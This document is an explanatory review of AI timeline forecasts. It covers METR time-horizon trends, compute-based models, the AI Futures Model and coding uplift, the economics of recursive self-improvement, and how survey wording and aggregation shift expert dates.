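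These dates come from six of the ten runs of the statistical model. The other four fit the scores equally well but imply that AI will soon pass every human group on long tasks and is still below the average person on puzzles. The runs can disagree this much because only 6% of the combinations of test and test-taker have a score. The index gives a date for a broader range of skills than the time horizon does, but its human levels are much less certain.

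### Older forecasts based on computing power

Earlier forecasters had no good measure of what AI could do, so they extended the trend in computing power. Cotra's 2020 draft report, known as "biological anchors", estimated how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. It then estimated when somebody would be able and willing to pay for that much computation.

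The anchors are biological quantities that might indicate how much computation is needed. If a human brain does about 10^15 operations a second, it has done about 10^24 by age 32. The highest anchor, about 10^41, covers all the computation done by nervous systems over evolution. Several anchors in between are based on an artificial network with roughly the brain's capacity, and they differ in how long the network must act before it learns whether it has succeeded. Cotra's weighted mixture of the anchors gave a median of about 2050, which she moved to about 2040 in 2022.

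Companies passed 10^24 operations in a single training run in 2022 without producing transformative AI, but Cotra had allowed for AI learning much less efficiently than a child. Her assumption about software now looks too cautious. She expected better algorithms to halve the computation needed for training every two to three years, but researchers at Epoch later estimated a halving about every eight months for language models. Over six years, the computation needed would fall about 500-fold at Epoch's rate, compared with about fivefold if it halved every two and a half years.

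Epoch's Direct Approach, from 2023, replaced the biology with measurements of language models. Larger models predict text with less error, and the error falls predictably as computation grows. As the error shrinks, a judge has to read more text to tell the model's writing from a person's. If the excess error is 0.01 natural-logarithm units per word fragment, an ideal judge needs about 460 fragments to be confident at odds of 100 to 1. At a tenth of that error, the judge needs 4,600. Epoch assumed that a model whose output could pass for an expert's for the length of a scientific paper could also do the work of writing one, and estimated how much computation that would take.

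It presented the result as an upper limit, because a model might be able to do research without imitating researchers perfectly. Since then, much of AI's progress has come from rewarding models for solving problems and letting them compute for longer before they answer. A model's accuracy at predicting text doesn't reflect either of these well. Time horizons and capability indices have the advantage of measuring results directly, whatever produced them.

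### Does the trend hold for messy work?

METR's original tasks come with clear instructions, and a program scores the result. Kwa and colleagues rated most of them on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether a mistake is irreversible or the situation keeps changing. The average task had about 3 of the 16, and none had more than 8. The researchers estimated that writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15.

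Among tasks of the same length, each additional kind of messiness lowered AI's success rate by about eight percentage points. But AI improved about as fast on messier tasks as on cleaner ones. On tasks under an hour, its success rate rose by 40 percentage points in both groups between January 2023 and May 2025. If this also holds for real work, messiness delays the date when AI matches experts but doesn't change the growth rate. For example, if messiness makes AI's time horizon ten times shorter, the horizon needs 3.3 more doublings to reach the same length, which takes about 13 months if it doubles every four months.

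The reply assumes that AI continues to improve at the same rate on messy work as on clean work. The technology writer Ramez Naam disputes this in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on real research than METR's chart does, and that the gap is growing.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November report on how its own researchers use AI, estimates the share of tasks that agents completed on their own. Between March and October, that share rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting a METR-style curve to these numbers gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October.

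By this rough estimate, the horizon on OpenAI's real work doubled about every five months. It was almost 20 times shorter than the working week reported for Astra, but it was growing almost as fast. If that trend continued, AI would reach one-year tasks at 50% success in late 2030, compared with spring 2028 on METR's tasks.

The result at 80% success is closer to Naam's. The same curves put the 80% horizon at about 13 minutes in March and 16 in October, so it barely grew. This evidence is weak, because the estimates rely on extending the curves far below the shortest tasks in the data, and OpenAI's researchers may also have started giving their agents different kinds of work. But Naam also finds the slowest growth at 80%. AI may be getting better at occasionally finishing long research tasks without getting much more dependable on short ones. If so, an employer who needs dependable work should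 expect a later date than the 50% trend implies.

### When AI outgrows the tests

A horizon is hard to measure once AI can do most of the available tasks, because the task length at which it succeeds half the time is then close to or beyond the longest of them. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, whose estimated horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours. That range spans more than three and a half doublings, or over a year of progress at the recent rate.

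METR's longer tasks help with this, but their lengths are estimates, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting. Timing people on jobs that last weeks is expensive, and fewer than half of the human attempts at the longest original tasks succeeded. If the estimates are 50% too high, the date moves by only two or three months. A bias that grows with task length would move the date more, because it would change the slope of the trend.

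METR also added tasks that need judgement. It asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. There are no earlier results on these tasks, so forecasters can't yet extend a trend to a date. The results show that a model can manage week-long programming tasks and still be poor at deciding what is worth doing.

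### From long tasks to all tasks

METR found similar exponential growth in several fields besides software, but with very different horizons. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. If the horizon for using a computer by sight is 40 to 100 times shorter than for programming, as in the finding mentioned earlier, it is about five to seven doublings behind. If each doubling takes four months, computer use would reach any given horizon roughly two years after programming.

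The date for TED-AI depends on AI's weakest skills, but the best trend data are about programming, one of its strongest. Forecasters usually reply that programming matters most because AI that can do AI research may speed up progress on everything else. But that argument relies on a prediction about how AI research works instead of on a trend.

The growth rate could also change for simpler reasons. METR prefers a steady exponential because it fits past growth well and that growth shows no sign of levelling off. But growth that will eventually level off looks much the same in its early stages, so a good fit can't rule out levelling off later. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, estimated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It attributed the faster growth to reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for successful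 attempts, and predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. Companies could increase this training quickly while it was a small part of their spending, but once it is a large part, it can grow only about as fast as their budgets.

Tenfold growth a year means a doubling time of 3.6 months, the rate reported in November. So the slowdown hadn't appeared by autumn 2026, though the prediction still has a year to come true. If the doubling time went back to seven months at the end of 2026, AI that could do tasks of one working week in September would reach one-year tasks in mid-2029 instead of spring 2028.

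## What happens to the forecast if AI speeds up AI research?

If AI helps people build better AI, progress could speed up as AI improves. Most forecasters with early dates expect this effect, but extending a trend at a steady rate leaves it out. Suppose AI is six years away from matching top experts at the 2025 pace of progress. If AI's help doubled that pace, the wait would be three years. If the pace doubled again after a year, the first year would bring two years' worth of progress and the second would bring four, so the wait would be two years.

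How much the forecast date moves depends on how much of AI research AI can speed up and how much the slower parts delay the rest.

### How the AI Futures Model works

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) simulates research at a leading AI company. Its main inputs are computing power, human researchers and AI labour, and it links them in a loop:

1. Human engineers and AI agents together supply coding labour.
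2. Coding labour and computing power determine how fast the company can run experiments.
3. Research taste, meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them, determines how much each experiment improves the company's methods.
4. Better methods and more computing power for training produce a more capable AI. If the methods become twice as efficient and the company trains with three times the computing power, "effective compute" rises sixfold.
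5. The new AI writes better code and has better taste, and the loop starts again.

Two things work against this feedback loop. Good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and growth in computing power may slow as companies run short of chips, energy or investment. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project added a third, the delay between finding a better training method and finishing a new model trained with it. Allowing for this delay makes very fast progress less likely.

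The loop passes through several milestones, though not always in exactly this order.

| Milestone | What the AI can do |
|---|---|
| Automated coder | Replace a company's whole coding staff |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Match the top human researcher's taste and fully automate AI research |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Exceed the company's top researcher by twice as much as that researcher exceeds its median one |
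| TED-AI | Match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Artificial superintelligence | Exceed the best humans by twice as much as they exceed the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

Coding matters most at first. After the automated coder arrives, the company can run experiments quickly but still needs people to choose them, so the next stage depends on how well AI can choose experiments. Once AI does this as well as the best researchers, it can keep improving AI without people. In some simulations superintelligence follows within months, while in others progress stalls until the company gets more computing power.

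The date for TED-AI is rougher than the one for the automated coder because the model tracks skill at AI research. The project's estimate of how that skill translates into law, medicine and other fields is a guess.

Only some of the numbers in the model come from data, and the forecasters estimate the rest by intuition. The forecast also depends heavily on how they build the model. The AI Futures Project's December 2025 version put the median date for full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had. The project said that modelling changes had shifted its views more than new evidence had.

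A later correction addressed double counting of AI's help. The earlier versions treated today's pace of progress as the pace people would achieve without AI. If AI has already doubled the pace, a forecaster who doubles today's pace again to account for AI's help will predict four times the unaided human pace, when the correct figure is two times.

### Three ways to date the automated coder

The original model used METR's time horizon to estimate when the automated coder would arrive, which required choosing the horizon at which an AI could replace a coding staff. In April 2026, Kokotajlo cut his requirement from three years to one year at 80% success because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a doubling time of four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. The AI Futures Project now considers the method's weaknesses "huge" because the choice of horizon is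 so uncertain and people disagree strongly about how much the trend will steepen.

The August 2026 update added two other methods. One uses the leading AI company's annual revenue, which has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The forecasters extend that relationship and guess how much revenue a company would have when it first had an automated coder. But revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company uses to serve customers.

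The third method, which gets the most weight, uses coding uplift, or how many times faster engineers work with AI. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the forecasters extrapolate the growth of uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo estimated that current uplift was 2, that uplift minus 1 was doubling every five months, and that the automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, the automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

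The table changes one of his numbers at a time.

| Uplift now | Doubling time | Uplift at automated coder | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2028 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 20 | Spring 2030 |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | Autumn 2027 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | Late 2027 |
| 2 | 10 months | 20 | Early 2030 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | Autumn 2028 |

The last row shows why the AI Futures Project prefers uplift. In the full model, the automated coder corresponds to an uplift of about 32, and using that figure instead of 20 delays the date by only about four months. The project also expects uplift to grow more steadily with effective compute than time horizons do.

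Current uplift is much harder to estimate. Kokotajlo treats 1.04, from METR's follow-up trial with developers, as roughly a lower bound. At the high end, Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4 in an internal survey in April 2026. Switching between those two figures moves the forecast date by about two and a half years.

The doubling time is uncertain too. Anthropic's surveys show uplift rising from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which would mean that uplift minus 1 doubled about every two months. The project lengthened this to 3.5 months because the later survey asked about Claude Mythos Preview, a model above Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo argues that even if staff exaggerate, the growth would still be fast unless they exaggerate more than they used to. But the two results aren't quite comparable, because the first is a median from a group selected for heavy use of Claude Code, Anthropic's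 coding agent, and the second is a different kind of average. Kokotajlo settled on five months partly because other researchers he respects thought growth was slower.

A large uplift also doesn't mean that AI can work without people. Suppose AI did 95% of coding instantly and people did the other 5% at their usual speed. Coding would be 20 times faster, but nothing would get finished if the people left. The AI Futures Project's full model assumes that AI will eventually be able to do every coding task. That is reasonable for coding in the long run, but the forecast date then depends on an assumption about how long after the other tasks AI will be able to do the last ones, which can't be worked out from uplift.

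The three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. The agreement would count for more if different people had chosen the inputs. The project acknowledges that its forecasters may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views, and one of them saw results from the simple uplift model before setting his own uplift inputs.

### The dates and their conditions

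AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Apart from Kokotajlo requiring a shorter horizon, the main reason was that both now thought METR's horizon was doubling about every four months instead of every five and a half. The August update moved both dates slightly earlier again.

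In April, their medians for TED-AI also moved earlier by about a year and a half. Kokotajlo's median had been 2030, with an 80% range from 2027 to some time after 2050. In the comments on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one reader read the new charts as giving about a 50% chance by July 2029.

Lifland's range is even wider. In December 2025 he gave the automated coder a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027, a 50% chance by mid-2032 and a 90% chance by 2085. With his settings, the model had produced a median of late 2030. He added over a year and a half, mostly to allow for undiscovered mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data. He had made a similar adjustment to the previous model, which predicted a superhuman coder by December 2028, and he thought his later date of 2030 had held up better.

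Brendan Halstead, who joined the forecast in August, also doesn't fully trust the model. With his inputs, it gave a 70% chance of an automated coder (AI that can replace a coding staff) by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He lowered these to 60% and 80%.

These forecasts assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. The AI Futures Project was unclear about this before August, when some of its forecasters were making the assumption and others hadn't thought much about it. If governments slow AI down, the milestones could arrive years later than forecast even if the forecasters were right about the technology. Anyone planning around these dates has to add their own estimate of such delays.

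Early in 2026, Greenblatt raised his estimate of the chance that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. He did so mainly because AI had become much better than he expected at very large software projects whose results are easy to check. His forecast, in a Redwood Research post, allows for ordinary regulation but mostly ignores aggressive attempts to slow AI down.

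In *Automating AI Research* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark puts the chance of AI research with no human involvement by the same date at more than 60%. He means an AI that "could plausibly autonomously build its own successor". This is probably an easier milestone than Greenblatt's. An AI might be able to build a slightly better successor on its own but take three times as long as it would with human researchers, which would fail Greenblatt's 5% test. The difference in wording may explain part of the gap between 60% and 30%, though Clark also seems to expect faster progress.

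OpenAI has set a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher. The target shows what the company is trying to do and perhaps what its leaders consider possible, but it comes with no probability, and a company might set a target it expects to miss.

### Why ten times the labour may bring less than twice the progress

Most AI research needs both labour and experiments. An AI that writes code in a minute instead of a day can't shorten a two-week training run.

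If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole job becomes this many times faster:

1 ÷ (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*)

Suppose a 100-day research project needs 50 days of labour and 50 days of experiments. If AI makes the labour ten times faster but the experiments take as long as before, the labour takes 5 days and the whole project takes 55, so it is only about 1.8 times faster. Even if the labour took no time, the project would be only twice as fast.

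The size of the speed-up makes a large difference to the forecast. If four years of progress remain at the old pace, a tenfold speed-up would cut the wait to about five months, while a 1.8-fold one would cut it to a little over two years.

The calculation assumes that researchers keep working the same way, and they probably wouldn't. With plenty of cheap labour, a company could plan each experiment more carefully, look for bugs before starting it, or choose research that needs less computing power. Lifland expects companies to shift towards such research. If AI also helped the company learn as much from 25 days of experiments as it used to from 50, the project would take 30 days and be 3.3 times faster.

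Getting more from each experiment takes research taste, so the dispute about computing power is partly about how quickly AI's taste will improve. Greenblatt thinks AI has poor taste in many fields and that its taste is improving much more slowly than its ability to carry out long tasks. He writes that, at the current rate, AI seems at least several years away from matching top experts at using expensive resources. But he thinks much current progress comes from fairly uninteresting research, so very fast AIs with mediocre taste could still speed up progress a lot.

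Halstead is more optimistic, because preliminary results from the research group P-Zero Research suggest that Claude Opus 5 has about as much research taste as human experts. Those results cover only tasks with verifiable answers, where AI is usually strongest. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested had to judge for themselves what would count as good evidence, and they did it badly. Those agents used the older Opus 4.8, so some of the difference could come from real improvement between the two models.

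Greenblatt's own tests show a similar split. On two large software projects whose results were easy to check, his AI agents did what he estimated was 3 to 12 months of useful work. On an AI research task that people had already optimised heavily, the agents made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress. They spent most of their time on small adjustments and weren't very good at finding ideas or deciding which to pursue.

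METR found something similar with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans*, 82 improvements had made training 33 times faster. Two of the most active contributors told METR they had spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work. METR estimated that each 1% gain in speed took people about 16 hours, worth roughly $2,500. It then gave six AI models a budget of up to $10,000 to improve an already highly optimised version, and they made only small contributions. At the estimated human rate, $10,000 would have paid for about four percentage points of progress.

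Both tests started from work that was already very good, which is hard for people to improve too. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps someone pick apples. A robot that can reach only the low branches is very useful in a fresh orchard and nearly useless on a tree that people have already picked. AI companies have both new projects and ones that people have already improved a lot. A new type of chip or training method creates many easy improvements at once, so these tests probably understate how much AI helps overall. But AI's results on new projects overstate how long that help will last.

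### What the AI companies measure

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff went from writing code themselves to copying short pieces from chatbots, and then to using agents that edit whole files. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, a newsletter article about Anthropic's report, Claude now writes 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before Claude Code's preview release. Code output per person has risen eightfold.

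An eightfold increase in code can come with a smaller increase in research speed, because some of the extra code may be longer than necessary or support experiments that nobody would have bothered to run before. The survey of Anthropic's staff gave an average coding uplift of 4, and METR's estimate of the company's overall speed-up was about 2. These figures measure different things at slightly different times, but they get smaller as the measure gets closer to actual progress.

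Under the formula above, they could all be true. METR attributed about 80% of the doubling to AI, which would be a speed-up of about 1.8 times. A company where coding was half the work and became eight times faster would also speed up by about 1.8 times. Nobody outside Anthropic knows the real shares, so this example shows only that coding output could rise hugely while the pace of research rises much less.

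OpenAI has published a chart of its median researcher's daily spending on coding agents. Willison (2026) writes on his blog that it shows spending rising from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. He guesses that the steep rise at the end of July came when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. The chart is good evidence that researchers find the agents worth using, but it doesn't measure what the agents accomplish, since a researcher can spend $600 on failed attempts. OpenAI's figures for the share of tasks that agents complete alone, discussed earlier, are better evidence of results.

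Google DeepMind sets two thresholds for how much its models can automate or accelerate AI research. According to the forecasting service FutureSearch (2026), the documentation for Gemini 4 Argon lists both as not reached. FutureSearch gives about a 31% chance that Google DeepMind will report crossing one by the end of 2027.

The companies report nearly all of these figures themselves, and they decide what to measure and when to publish. A company has a reason to make its AI look productive when it is raising money, but also a reason to conclude that it hasn't reached a threshold above which it has promised extra precautions. METR's partly redacted estimate for Anthropic is the closest thing to an outside check.

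### Would the loop keep itself going?

AI could double the pace of research and then not speed it up any further. The forecast would shorten to months only if each improvement made the next one come sooner.

Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, working with the research group Forethought, have modelled how this could happen through software alone. Suppose AIs do all the research at a company. If a better method lets the same AI run on half as many chips, the company can run twice as many AI researchers without buying more chips. The next improvement will be harder to find, but the larger number of researchers might still find it sooner.

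For example, suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months. If the next one needs 1.5 times as much research but twice as many AIs are working on it, it takes 9 months, and the one after that takes a little under 7. If this pattern never stopped, efficiency would double infinitely many times within four years, so something would have to stop it. But if each doubling needed 2.5 times as much research as the last, the doublings would take 12, 15 and then almost 19 months, and progress would keep slowing even though AIs were doing all the work.

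Full automation of AI research therefore doesn't guarantee an explosion in AI capabilities. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) write in *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), that AI is becoming an integral part of research at leading companies, and that some observers take this as a sign that full automation is coming. Even if those observers are right, people who agree about automation can disagree by years about what follows, depending on how fast they think ideas get harder to find.

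Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, turn this into a condition that researchers could in principle measure. They call an acceleration "self-sustaining" if AI progress would keep speeding up with no growth in human staff or computing power. Better algorithms affect the search for further improvements in two ways. They change how hard the next improvement is to find, and they make AI more capable, which helps with the search. Cunningham and colleagues measure each effect as an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing caused by a 1% change in another. The acceleration is self-sustaining if:

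*direct effect* + (*effect of algorithms on AI's capability* × *effect of capability on research*) > 1

Suppose 1% better algorithms raise the rate of new improvements by 0.4% directly and by another 0.5% through more capable AI. The total is 0.9%. Because this is less than 1%, improvements arrive faster, but the algorithms' yearly percentage growth slows. By the time algorithms are ten times better, that growth has fallen to about 79% of its starting rate. If the effect through AI were 0.7% instead, the total would be 1.1%, and growth would have risen to about 126% of its starting rate.

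Even the loop that fizzles out makes a big difference. Without help from AI, the total would be 0.4 and growth would have fallen to 25% of its original rate. So a forecaster can reject an explosion and still expect AI's help to make the date much earlier.

Past research suggests that the direct effect alone is below 1 for AI, as it is in industries from farming to semiconductors. The outcome then depends on how much research productivity rises as AI becomes more capable. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the acceleration becomes self-sustaining if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the actual figure has been 9% since coding agents appeared. If the index rises 15 points in a year, productivity would rise 3.6-fold at 9% a point and eightfold at 15%.

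On these numbers the loop isn't self-sustaining yet, but neither number is very reliable. The 9% comes from gains engineers reported, and METR's first trial found that developers can badly overestimate how much AI helps them. But the return has been rising, so an average since coding agents first appeared may understate the current figure. In a METR note about the work, *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), two of the economists call the calibration "very loose" and write that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

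Companies could narrow the uncertainty by publishing more. Cunningham and colleagues want to know how fast algorithms are improving inside the companies, how research spending is split among staff, data, experiments and running AI, and what share of technical advances AI produces. The spending breakdown would show whether labour is closer to half of the work or a tenth of it.

Ramez Naam's argument about real research suggests that AI progress may speed up research less than test results imply. If AI's horizon on companies' own projects is short and falling further behind its horizon on tests, each extra point on an index adds less to research than it appears to. OpenAI's figures support him more on work that must be dependable than on work where a 50% success rate is enough. Which kind of work matters more for speeding up AI research depends on how much time and computing power checking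 takes. A researcher who can test ten proposed speed improvements in an hour benefits from an AI that is right half the time, but a researcher whose tests each take a week of computing may not.

A shortage of computing power could also slow the loop. Cunningham and colleagues note that better algorithms have historically depended on more computing power, and that electricity and capital may limit future growth in computing power. If so, AI progress could slow just as AI takes over more of the research.

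Even a self-sustaining acceleration might be narrow. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish an AI's ability to optimise algorithms from the broader abilities that most of the economy needs, which may respond less to better algorithms. A company's models could improve quickly at AI research but slowly at diagnosing patients or negotiating contracts. Lifland expects the broader abilities to follow fairly soon. In December 2025 he gave a 60% chance that superintelligence would arrive within three years of the automated coder. A forecaster who expects a narrower acceleration should bring forward the date for automated AI research much more than the date for TED-AI.

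## What dates do surveys, expert panels and forecasting sites give?

A survey combines many people's own dates rather than modelling progress. AI researchers surveyed at the end of 2024 gave a combined 50% date of 2042 for machines that can do every task. In spring 2026, experts on a standing panel gave 2050 for a milestone that excludes physical work. A group of AI safety specialists gave 2033 for one that includes it. These groups answered different questions, but they also seem to hold different views. Even within one survey, changing a question's wording can move the date by more than 50 years.

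### Four waves of the same survey

Grace and her colleagues ran their 2023 survey for AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods lists four waves, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The questions hardly change between waves, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), so the results can be compared. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the latest wave, gives the 50% date for HLMI (machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers) for each wave.

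| Wave | 50% date for HLMI | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

The forecast date barely changed in the six years to 2022. It then came forward by 12 years in the fourteen months before the 2023 survey, a period that included the release of ChatGPT.

Some of that jump could come from a change in who answered. AI Impacts reports that the 2022 wave had about 700 participants from two leading AI venues (conferences or journals), while the 2023 wave had 2,778 from six. The further five-year shift in 2024 is harder to explain this way, because that wave also drew on six venues.

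For the 2024 wave, AI Impacts emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 replies, about 10%. It analysed 1,580 of them after removing replies from people it had invited by mistake. It asked the questions in December 2024 but published the results only in September 2026. The researchers therefore gave the 2042 date before GPT-5 was released, and they might well give an earlier one now.

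Low response rates are a problem if the people who reply have different views from those who don't. A reader commenting under Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) pointed out that only 15% of those invited in 2023 took part, and suspected that researchers who weren't worried about AI never opened the survey. If those researchers also expect slower progress, the survey's dates are too early. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, adds that people who choose to work on AI may be unusually optimistic about it.

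The survey also has a bias in the other direction, toward later dates. Portfolio reports that it probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the six venues. Those researchers work with the newest models and tend to expect faster progress. Grace and colleagues tried to measure participation bias, but the opinions of people who did not take the survey are hard to check.

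### How the question changes the answer

The 2023 survey gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047, but a 50% chance of automating every occupation only by 2116. Vive USA's *¿Cuándo la IA superará a los humanos?*, a news report on the results, adds that the chance of automating every occupation reached 10% by 2037. In the 2024 wave, the 50% dates were 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for every occupation. The gap between them had shrunk from 69 years to 56, but it was still more than four times the biggest change in the HLMI date between waves.

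Another wording effect in the survey gets less attention. AI Impacts asked half of the respondents for the year by which a milestone would have a given chance of happening, and the other half for the chance that it would happen by a given year. Someone with settled views should give consistent answers to both. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the raw answers from 2023 and found that the second version produces later dates. The table shows the median answers.

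| Milestone | How long until a 50% chance? | What chance within 20 years? |
|---|---|---|
| Every task (HLMI) | 20 years | 30% |
| Every occupation | 70 years | 2% |

People asked to name the year when HLMI would reach a 50% chance gave a date 20 years away, in about 2043. Those asked to name a probability gave it only a 30% chance by then, and their median didn't reach 50% until about 2063, 40 years away. AI Impacts assigned people from the same population to the two versions, so the 20-year difference comes from the form of the question. One possible reason is that asking about the next 40 years makes a 40-year wait seem normal, but the survey doesn't test this.

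Adamczewski gives a similar example for retail sales. Among people asked how likely the work was to be automated by 2043, the median answer was 50%. Among those asked in which year the chance would reach 50%, about 85% named 2043 or earlier.

Respondents also gave very different answers to the same question. When asked how many years it would take for HLMI to have a 50% chance of existing, 15% said seven or fewer and another 15% said 50 or more.

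### Turning thousands of answers into one curve

AI Impacts fits a gamma curve to each respondent's three answers because it needs each person's probability for every year to combine the two forms of the question. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually can't match all three answers exactly. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Adamczewski tried a more flexible curve that matches every answer, but the combined result changed little because the errors mostly affect the ends of individual curves.

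The way the curves are combined matters more. Averaging the years doesn't work, because a few people give enormous numbers. In 2023 the average answer for a 50% chance of automating every occupation was about 784,000 years, compared with a median of 70. AI Impacts instead takes each calendar year in turn and averages the respondents' probabilities for that year. The alternative is to take the median probability. Here is how the two methods would treat three imaginary respondents:

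| Chance of HLMI by | Anna | Ben | Carla | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2040 | 90% | 30% | 0% | 40% | 30% |
| 2060 | 100% | 50% | 5% | 52% | 50% |
| 2080 | 100% | 70% | 10% | 60% | 70% |

The average starts higher than the median because Anna is confident, and ends lower because Carla is doubtful. Adamczewski found the same pattern in every milestone he examined. The median curve rises later and then faster, which makes the group look more certain about the timing.

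Neither method describes a divided group well. Many respondents gave the automation of every occupation by 2080 or 2100 a probability near zero, and many others gave it one near 100%. A combined figure near 50% would describe almost none of them. The average also changes little when doubters become more confident. If one person says 10% and another says 1%, the average is 5.5%. If the second person lowers her estimate tenfold, to 0.1%, the average is still about 5%.

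Adamczewski's own version pools the tasks and occupations questions and uses the median. It gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. His reconstruction of the published HLMI curve gives 20% by 2031, 50% by 2047 and 80% by 2110. The 50% dates are 26 years apart, although both curves draw on the same survey.

Replacing 2047 with 2073 would be a mistake, because Adamczewski has only moderate confidence in pooling the two questions and very little in preferring the median to the average. Pooling also can't show which of two contradictory answers reflects what researchers believe. His more useful recommendation is to report the range of opinion and two points on the curve, instead of the 50% date alone. For example, a quarter of respondents put the chance by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%.

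### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its standing panel between 20 April and 11 May 2026. It asked how likely it was that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed, and when this would happen if it did. Its definition of AGI requires AI to beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

The median expert gave an 80% chance of agreement before 2100. Assuming it happens by then, the median expert gave a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a slightly earlier median of 2047.

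The forecast of AGI by 2050, which news reports may quote as what experts expect, assumes that the panel will agree before 2100. Multiplying each conditional probability by 0.8 accounts for the 20% chance that it won't.

| By | If it happens before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| About 2057 | 62.5% | 50% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, because 0.8 × 62.5% = 50%. The panel's conditional chance is 50% in 2050 and 75% in 2065, so if it rises evenly between those years, the overall median is about 2057. The same adjustment would move the superforecasters' median to about 2054 if their probabilities are spread over time in a similar way. These dates are approximate because they combine the medians of two separate answers, which may not match any one panellist's views.

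The adjusted date is also fairer to compare with HLMI's 2042. However, AI Impacts asks its respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption, while the Institute's panellists can allow for a war or a ban on AI that delays or prevents AGI.

Other answers from the same wave suggest that the panel expects slower progress than recent trends imply. The median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. In March 2026, Claude Mythos Preview could complete tasks of about three hours with 80% success. If that length doubles every four months, it would reach eight hours around September 2026. Portfolio also reports that the median panellist expects much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies.

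The panel also rated how much AI would matter by 2040, on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. On average, experts gave a 24% chance that AI would be as important as agriculture and an 11% chance that it would be as important as the rise of humans. The total of 35% is well above their roughly 20% chance of AGI by 2039, although the two aren't strictly comparable because the first is based on averages and the second on medians. Many panellists seem to think that AI could transform society before most of them would call it AGI.

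### Forecasting what the other panellists will say

The Institute asks about the panel's future opinion because nobody else can settle whether AGI exists. This lets the question be scored, but the forecast date then includes any time the panel takes to recognize AGI. An expert who expects AGI in 2045, and expects most colleagues to take another five years to accept it, should answer 2050.

The Institute made a clearer mistake with a different question. It described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030 and asked what share of the panel would say that each one best matched reality. The average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, which the Institute's report first presented as the probability that the scenario would happen. Readers objected under *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, a forum post announcing the project, and one who writes as titotal published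 a full breakdown of the error. The Institute then reworded the report to match the question.

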